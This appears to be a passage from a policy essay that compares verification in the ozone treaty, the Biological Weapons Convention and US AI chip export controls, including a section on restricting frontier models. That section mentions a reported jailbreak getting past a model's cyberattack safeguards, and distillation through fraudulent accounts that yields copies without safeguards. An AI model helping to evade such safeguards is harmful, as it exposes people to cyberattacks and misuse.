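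Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and the environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", which is close to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. They also think the large European producers shared DuPont's long-term interests, because those companies could make the substitutes too. If so, the protocol would have been a poor way to ruin European rivals such as ICI and Atochem.

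Benedick (2005), for his part, told the US Senate that the European Community had been "the primary opponent of action" and that Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had sided with economic interests. Their governments had argued that alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work. Benedick was not a neutral witness, but alternatives did become available, and cost mattered less than the opponents had claimed.

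Almost immediately after the signing in September 1987, instruments on American research aircraft detected chlorine monoxide over Antarctica. This was strong evidence that chlorine compounds were destroying the ozone, and it did not depend on what DuPont hoped to earn.

### Delay, money and trade

Poorer countries had a different complaint. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and they were asking everyone else to stop just as demand for refrigerators was growing in China and India. The companies that had supplied the old chemicals would also sell the substitutes. The complaint was well founded, since the treaty did the most harm to small producers in developing countries, which could not make the substitutes.

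The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its limits. During that time, a country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could increase its use up to that level. This was closer to a common ceiling than to a freeze, although the ceiling would eventually be lowered.

China and India still stayed out. In London in 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and to set up a fund that would pay the extra costs of switching in developing countries. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and the donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the donors cannot set its terms alone. Developing countries also wanted companies to be required to license the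 substitutes, but the industrialised countries refused, which protected DuPont and its competitors.

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from them. The protocol capped each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Outsiders could fairly call this coercion, but the rules allowed an exception for any non-member that the members found to be complying with the limits. The nuclear suppliers exempted India by name, while this exception depended on a condition that any country could meet and that followed from the treaty's purpose.

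Trade limits work better when combined with money. In another invented example, switching costs a country 10 and brings it benefits worth 3, while the trade limits cost an outsider 4. The country would lose 7 by joining and only 4 by refusing, so it refuses. If the fund pays 8 of the 10, the country gains 1 by joining and would join even without the trade limits. Critics would then find it much harder to accuse the treaty of holding the country back, because the country is better off inside it.

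Donors have become less generous. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the protocol's Ozone Secretariat. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives a campaign group's estimate that developing countries need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion, although the group recommended only about as much as the fund had for 2024–2026.

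### What happened to the ozone layer

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs last for decades or longer. Levels of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

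The ozone hole varies with the weather, so a single year proves little. In 2025 it was unusually weak, missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles, because of an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had been at their 2000 level. This comparison understates what the treaty achieved, since without it the level would presumably have kept rising after 2000.

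The full 2026 scientific assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The previous assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

Part of the problem is an exemption that lets chemical companies keep using ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the material would escape. Feedstock emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed*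 (2026). Negotiators who believed the 0.5% figure had a good reason for the exemption, but if the members keep it unchanged now, the industry's interests will be the better explanation.

The HFCs that DuPont developed do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol's first limits had made HFCs profitable, but in 2016 its members agreed to cut their use by 80% by 2047.

Governments report their own production and trade, and outsiders can check the totals by measuring the air. Scientists noticed an unexplained rise in CFC-11 this way, and The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* summarises reporting that traced illegal production to China. Reported emissions of HFC-23, another potent greenhouse gas, now also differ from the amount that scientists find in the atmosphere. In November 2026 the members encouraged one another to share HFC-23 measurements voluntarily but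 could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

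## The Biological Weapons Convention and the secret Soviet programme

Scientists detected the illegal production of CFC-11 by measuring the air, but a biological weapons programme leaves no such trace unless something goes badly wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these programmes but gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and signed it, while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. It is the clearest known case of a government signing a limit and then ignoring it, as suspicious rivals always fear.

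### A ban without inspectors

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. It also bans weapons designed to use them. The article doesn't list forbidden substances or set a maximum quantity, so whether work is legal depends largely on whether the person doing it intends to develop, for example, a vaccine or a weapon.

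A member that suspects another of breaking the convention may consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, and all members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself, an arrangement that Baruch had refused to accept for atomic energy.

The Soviet Union at first wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons, while Britain proposed in July 1969 to deal with biological weapons alone. The United States backed Britain. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, American officials argued that many countries kept chemical weapons to deter attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. They thought biological weapons presented "less intractable problems".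 A country that does not plan to retaliate with biological weapons has less to lose if its rival cheats. Moscow had also resisted foreign inspectors since Gromyko's day, so insisting on them would probably have prevented a treaty. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the convention in December 1971, partly because it rightly thought the controls inadequate.

### Nixon goes first

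On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty or asking Moscow for anything in return. He gave the danger of global epidemics as his reason (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he promised to seek "necessary safeguards" in the British draft convention and said that American intelligence would keep watching other countries.

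Without inspectors, detecting violations depended mostly on intelligence, which was poor. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose 2012 history of the Soviet programme is reviewed in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

Nixon did better on the test of self-binding than Hughes, whose offer depended on the other navies. But he may not have given up much, since the United States had nuclear weapons and some people at the time thought biological weapons had little military use. A nuclear power also gains if a cheaper means of mass killing is illegal for everyone. Once Nixon had renounced the weapons, the convention required the United States to give up almost nothing more, so even a Soviet promise that nobody could check seemed worth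 having. The risk was that a government that trusts such a promise may prepare less well for an attack.

The Soviet government did not seem impressed. In August 1972 its health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team through former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, since the visit could confirm only that work had stopped at those sites.

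### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in about 1928 and had stagnated by the late 1960s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build a much larger one to between 1969 and 1971. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation in the microbiological industry but answered to a directorate of the defence ministry. It eventually employed some 30,000 to 40,000 people in research institutes, design offices and factories. The military also had its own institutes.

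In March 1971, at about the time of these decisions, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a joint treaty and proposed a ban on biological weapons alone. The evidence doesn't show that this was part of a single plan to keep the Americans disarmed while the Soviet Union rearmed. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one, and so few officials had clearance that many of the diplomats may not have known about it. But the political leaders who approved signing the treaty also approved the programme.

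Some of the pressure for the secret programme came from scientists who wanted money. Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted to catch up. He reportedly said the party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Both men had reason to exaggerate the American threat.

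In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The American government questioned the Soviet government but had no right to send inspectors. When American scientists were able to investigate in the 1990s, they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

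Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Internal papers in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders debated how to cover it up while rebuffing American and British protests. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president and a former party chief in Sverdlovsk, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. He ordered the programme closed and promised to let American and British experts in, but the defence ministry kept them out of its institutes. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the work had always been defensive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, writing in 2012, could not say whether any of the work continued.

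### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists about their work in secret laboratories. All of them had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The briefers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. The briefings show what the government wanted its employees to believe, but its leaders may not have believed it themselves.

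American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet belief that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, asks whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever". Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, passed Moscow false information that such a programme existed, as did other channels. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they think Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same, and that the false stories may have contributed.

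The timing is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' review dates the campaign to the late 1960s, when the United States still had a real programme, while the newspaper describes stories that work continued after Nixon ended the programme. Only the later stories could have given Moscow the idea that Nixon's renunciation was a fraud, though earlier ones would have made him easier to doubt.

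Openness misled Moscow as well. In 1970 an American army journal published a speculative article on future biological weapons. Zilinskas points out that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed this one did too. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had moved their programme into companies and universities. Soviet officials would have found this reasonable, because they were about to hide their own programme in civilian institutes.

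There are also good reasons to doubt that the belief drove the decision. Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials had the raw reports showing that the United States had stopped, even if they did not pass them on. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to help generals get funding. *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes a nearly continuous series of false Soviet claims, from 1949 to 1988, that the United States had used biological weapons. The officials who produced these claims must have known that some were false, though their colleagues may have believed them.

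The programme would have been attractive even if the Americans had complied with the convention. Zilinskas argues that the general staff wanted a weapon that no adversary knew about or could defend against, and this advantage would have been greatest against a country that had disarmed. Many of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought the intended target was China, in which case American cheating hardly mattered.

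There is fairly good evidence that American disinformation reached Moscow, and it probably strengthened suspicions there. The evidence that it caused the programme is weak, because the relevant Soviet papers are still secret and the people who gave interviews were not senior enough to know why the leadership decided as it did. Even sincere suspicions would not have made the programme legal. The convention allowed a member to withdraw on three months' notice, but the Soviet Union stayed in and hid what it was doing.

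### The inspection protocol of 2001

Yeltsin's admission made the lack of inspection hard to defend, and in 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise based on declarations of relevant sites, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that in July speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported it as the basis for a decision. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the compromise, and the talks collapsed.

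Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare a more or less random selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of the declared sites, mostly in countries with large biotechnology industries and little interest in biological weapons.

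Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them, and receives 50 visits a year. A secret weapons laboratory that is as likely as any other site to be on the list has a 0.5% chance of a visit in a given year. If inspectors would recognise it on one visit in five, the chance of catching it is 0.1% a year, or about 2% over 20 years. If the government kept the laboratory off the list, routine visits would carry no risk of exposing it.

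Mahley also objected that visits would expose commercial secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal why it is more efficient than its rivals. The United States also had the largest programme of biodefence, or research on protection against biological attack, of any country in the talks. Mahley said that declaring all of it would show enemies too much, while declaring only part would let other countries hide weapons work in what they left out (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

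Some delegations had demanded that members stop using separate export controls against one another once the protocol was in force. Mahley refused, saying that the convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty". His government strongly supported the Australia Group, a group of supplier countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological technology. But under Article X of the convention, members promise one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty do for nuclear energy. The countries subject to the controls therefore had grounds for complaint.

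The protocol's defenders had answers to most of these objections. They argued that even a low chance of detection was better than none, and that a government caught making a false declaration would have had to explain it. The draft contained safeguards for confidential information, many of which the United States had asked for. A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks could have exposed the Sverdlovsk story years earlier. Mahley himself said that examining outbreaks was important and criticised other delegations for trying to restrict it. Supporters of the American decision replied that the talks would have failed anyway, because some governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention.

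Mahley denied that pharmaceutical companies had dictated the decision. The companies and the government had the same interests, so his denial is hard to test. His technical argument was strong, but he also said that no modification could make the draft work, which left other governments with no concession to offer. The United States would have given better evidence of good faith by naming terms it could accept, as would China when it refused to discuss warhead limits in 2026. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly paid a contractor to study Soviet-designed biological bomblets between 1997 and 2000. The stated purpose was defensive, and there is no good evidence that the United States kept an offensive programme after Nixon ended it. But lawyers disputed whether the project was legal, and an inspector would have had to judge it by its purpose.

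### When forbidden work looks like peaceful work

It is much harder to tell what a biological laboratory is for than a half-built battleship or a uranium separation plant. Biopreparat could hide among real drug makers, and Petrovsky's visit showed that an honest country has no good way to prove it is not doing the same. Inspections can also produce more false alarms than discoveries. If ten of the 10,000 sites in the earlier example were making weapons, inspectors who visited every site and wrongly suspected 2% of the innocent ones would raise about 200 false alarms. With the same one-in-five chance of recognising a weapons laboratory, they would find about two of the ten.

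This also makes a government's willingness to accept inspection weaker evidence of its sincerity. If inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, a cheating state has less reason to refuse them. Suppose 50% of strategic states would accept inspection, rather than the 10% in the first section's example. Acceptance would then raise an observer's confidence in a state's sincerity from 50% to only about 55%, rather than 86%. AI development is similarly hard to check wherever safe and dangerous work use the same chips and code.

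The most revealing evidence about the Soviet programme came from an accident at Sverdlovsk and from people who had worked in the programme. A treaty can make such evidence more likely by protecting witnesses and giving investigators access after an accident, even if routine visits would find little. The convention did neither, and Moscow admitted what had happened at Sverdlovsk only 13 years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

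## American chip export controls, 2022–2026

Advanced AI chips are much easier to track than biological weapons. A few companies design them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used that bottleneck to limit China's supply. Its export controls aren't an agreement, because China never consented to them, and the United States wrote them largely alone, without anything like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Chinese critics cite the controls more than anything else as evidence that American talk of AI safety is really about holding China back.

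### What officials said they wanted

Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. This was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he said, and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He added that the recent controls on Russia had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, which showed that export controls could also "impose costs on adversaries". He did not mention AI accidents or loss of control over AI.

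On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its export control agency, gave narrower reasons. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, and monitor its own citizens. BIS's legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also cites "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use. That policy is central to the American argument because if any Chinese company might pass its chips to the army, a rule against military use has to cover the whole country.

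The two explanations overlap, since a large lead in chips is also a military advantage, but they imply different stopping points. A government that only wanted to keep certain chips out of weapons could relax the controls once those chips no longer made much difference to weapons, while one that wanted the largest possible lead would have no such point. Sullivan, who stated the second aim, was the more senior official. Lamb (2022), answering the speech for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, blamed American strategy on a "Cold War mentality". Some Americans with no wish to help Beijing's case used similar language. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), a law firm's note for clients, describes the rules as a new approach to "technology containment".

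### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The 2022 rules required an American licence to sell China chips above a certain performance, or parts for a Chinese supercomputer. They covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so China could not simply buy them from TSMC instead. They also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make those chips. Licence applications for factories owned by Chinese companies faced a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would normally refuse them. BIS would decide case by case for factories in China owned by multinationals, such as the South Korean memory makers.

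BIS scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. The 2022 limit was a score of 4,800, just below that of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 scores about 15,800 and its B200 of 2024 about 36,000, so the unchanged limit fell from 96% of the best American chip's score to 30% and then 13%. Under the earlier sliding scale, the limit would have risen as chips improved, keeping a rival a fixed distance behind. A fixed limit leaves a rival further behind with each generation, unless it can make its own chips.

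At first the controls covered a powerful chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed those connections and sold China the results as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped connection speed from its test and added a limit on performance for a given chip area. Officials said the change would cover both models, Export Compliance Daily reported. The BIS release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) also describes a worldwide licence requirement for companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, meant to stop them from buying through foreign subsidiaries. Chips for consumer use were exempt, which fits a military purpose better than a plan to damage Chinese industry in general.

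Other details fit it less well. The 2022 rules covered factories making flash memory with 128 or more layers, which goes mostly into phones, computers and data storage. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says a further round in December 2024 aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic semiconductor industry. BIS treated both as risks to national security. It had a case, because a China that made its own advanced chips could ignore every other control. But impairing a rival's industry is what Beijing means by containment, whatever the reason for doing it.

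### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its chip export controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, China and other embargoed countries would normally be refused, and each remaining country would get an allocation. Large cloud companies could apply for a general permit to build abroad, with limits on where they put their chips. An American company with 100,000 chips would have had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States and at least 75,000 in the United States and its close allies combined, with no more than 7,000 in any other single country.

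The rule would also have controlled models for the first time. Exporters would have needed a licence for the weights (the trained parameters) of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Officials justified this partly by the danger that malicious actors would use AI to make chemical or biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. Of the reasons given for the controls up to then, this came closest to the concerns of a safety agreement. The rule would also have given better access to buyers that accepted safety and security conditions.

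But in the same announcement Sullivan said that the country had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", and that the rule would keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. The rule did not restrict what American companies trained at home, and it exempted open-weight models, which terrorists can download as easily as anyone else. The exemption may have been practical, because a licence does little once the weights are public. Even so, the rule was mainly about who would have powerful AI and where, and it restricted Americans much less than it restricted India or Poland.

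The AI diffusion rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration complained that the rule would burden American companies and insult friendly countries by putting them in a second tier.

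### Selling to the rival

The new administration's policy towards China is hard to describe as a single plan. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits. In July it reversed that decision, and in August it agreed to let the sales go ahead in return for 15% of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China chips well below its best so that Chinese developers would become "addicted" to American technology. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, and in November both sides suspended these measures for a year.

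In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% cut for the government. By BIS's measure of processing power, the H200 matches the H100 and is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. It also has more memory than the H100. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000, more than four times the old limit, and stayed under a limit on memory speed. Sellers had to get the chips tested in the United States and show that the sales would not leave American customers short. They could sell China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers.

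A government seeking the largest possible lead would not have allowed these sales in return for a quarter of the price. Either officials thought the military danger was smaller than their predecessors had claimed, or they thought the money and a quieter trade relationship were worth the risk. The January rule does protect an American advantage, since its cap on volume and its guarantee for American customers have more to do with relative supply than with what the Chinese army might do with an H200. But protecting an advantage while selling the chips is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's.

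Critics in Beijing could reply that Lutnick's policy was another form of containment, because Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia will buy less from Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips. That is a fair reading of Lutnick's policy but not of the 2022 rules, which gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Both policies were meant to give America an advantage, but by different means. Chinese officials seem to have taken the danger of dependence seriously. After the H20 came back on sale, they questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the chip and urged Chinese companies to avoid it.

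### November 2026: computing by the hour

Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips can still rent them in Malaysia. The Trump administration moved to restrict this on 15 November 2026, the week Trump met Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through data centres in third countries.

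According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another embargoed country access to computing power with a total processing score above 12 million. Existing centres that exceed the limit must get a licence within 90 days. The rule also covers using the chips to train models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which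 have the same processing score as H100s. A run of that size would be 2.7 times the limit. Smaller jobs can continue, and a company could presumably rent several smaller clusters in unconnected data centres, though this would be awkward for training one large model.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that they will end up in China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they report each month what they sent and to whom. American cloud companies can therefore build in Malaysia with less trouble than Malaysian ones, which is the kind of advantage Salop and Scheffman described. Security partly justifies the difference, because Washington can more easily punish an American company for a false report. But BIS could have offered the same exemption to local companies that let it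 inspect their records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

Another exemption, however, suggests that the American government is not trying to damage Chinese technology companies in general. Chinese companies are still allowed to rent any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show a user. These systems are central to the business of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and of China's online shops.

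American officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency announcing its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign of a split within the government. BIS had earlier advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, and had urged Congress to pass a law extending its authority. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, 18 months after officials had stopped treating it as policy.

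The official announcements put the reasons for the main rules as follows.

| Announcement | Military | Human rights | Competitive | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions | Surveillance of citizens | A passing reference to American leadership | None |
| October 2023 | Advanced weapons, electronic warfare | Facial recognition | None | None |
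| January 2025 | Weapons systems | Mass surveillance | Preserve and extend American leadership | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| November 2026 | "National security", without details | None | Promote American technology worldwide | None |

Safety appears only in the rule that nobody enforced. That weakens the claim that Washington used safety as a pretext for the chip controls, because it mostly offered no pretext. It also weakens any later claim that the controls were safety policy all along.

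### Restricting the models themselves

For three weeks in June 2026 the United States used export controls on AI models, and an American company suffered most of the harm. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic then switched the models off for all its customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

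In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It argued that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which rival models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company was also in a dispute with the government over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order may therefore have been meant partly to punish the company.

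The order's use of nationality is the hardest part to explain on safety grounds. An American criminal can use a jailbreak too, and a German hospital is no more dangerous than one in Ohio. Officials may have relied on nationality because export law lets them restrict foreigners' access but not Americans'. The order covered allies as well as China. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and concluded that the European Union needed its own AI.

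Lutnick lifted the order on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks". In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its future models, and report malicious use. Officials obtained these safety measures from an American company but had asked for nothing similar from the Chinese buyers of the H200.

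The dispute over distillation, in which a company copies a model by training its own on the original's outputs, is also about access to American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic argued that copies would lack the originals' safeguards, and that the campaign strengthened the case for chip controls because copying on that scale also requires chips. American agencies later made similar accusations, and China's Commerce Ministry responded that distillation was a common practice and complained of an American "monopoly".

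The ministry's reply was more of an excuse than a denial. Developers do routinely use distillation to make small versions of their own large models. That doesn't excuse distilling a competitor's model through fake accounts, though outsiders can't check the evidence, which is mostly in the accusers' own logs. The accusers' safety argument is sound, but it would apply equally to an American open-weight model whose users had removed its safeguards. Commercial harm better explains why the complaint is aimed at competitors.

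### Did the controls work?

Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that American laboratories could devote vast computing power to research, while his team needed most of its own to serve customers. These statements deserve some weight because they were inconvenient to make when Chinese officials prefer to say that the controls have failed. A developer may still blame chips to excuse a slow product or to win government support.

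Estimates agree that the United States has more computing power for AI than China, but they differ on how much more. ChinaTalk puts the American advantage at 16-fold for laboratories. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Epoch's figure compared whole countries rather than laboratories, and it included only the clusters Epoch could find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. He was defending his agency's record, but no one has suggested that Huawei was close to Nvidia's volume.

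The gap between models, estimated above at 2.7% in performance or about seven months in time, is much smaller than the gap in chips. The seven-month estimate is close to what ChinaTalk's figures imply after subtracting the benefit of distillation from the lead that extra compute should give, but the estimates are so rough that the match may be a coincidence. Controls also take time to have an effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the model's success is weak evidence about the rules that came afterwards.

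How much of the gap the controls caused is harder to say, because American companies were ahead before 2022 and have had far more money to spend. A simple formula gives a sense of the possible size. If developers' compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and the controls leave China with 1/*k* of the compute it would otherwise have had, they set it back by

ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if compute grows fourfold each year, cutting China's share in half sets China back six months, and cutting it to a quarter sets China back a year. The delay is permanent, but it grows only if the controls keep tightening. The fixed limit of 2022 tightened automatically as American chips improved, and the January 2026 rule gave up that advantage.

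### Time for safety, or the end of trust

Supporters of the controls argue that they give the leading developers more time for safety testing. If those developers are a year ahead of everyone else, they can spend part of that year testing a dangerous model without losing their lead. Amodei, who called for a slowdown and tighter controls together, reasons this way. A country short of chips is also less able to build something dangerous on its own.

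Reasonable evidence supports the first half of this argument, since the controls have probably made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive. The second half assumes that Americans will use the extra time for safety, and there is little evidence of that so far. None of the chip rules required American developers to slow down or test anything. Trump's goal is the lead itself, and giving it up for safety would defeat that purpose. A seven-month lead would in any case allow only a short pause.

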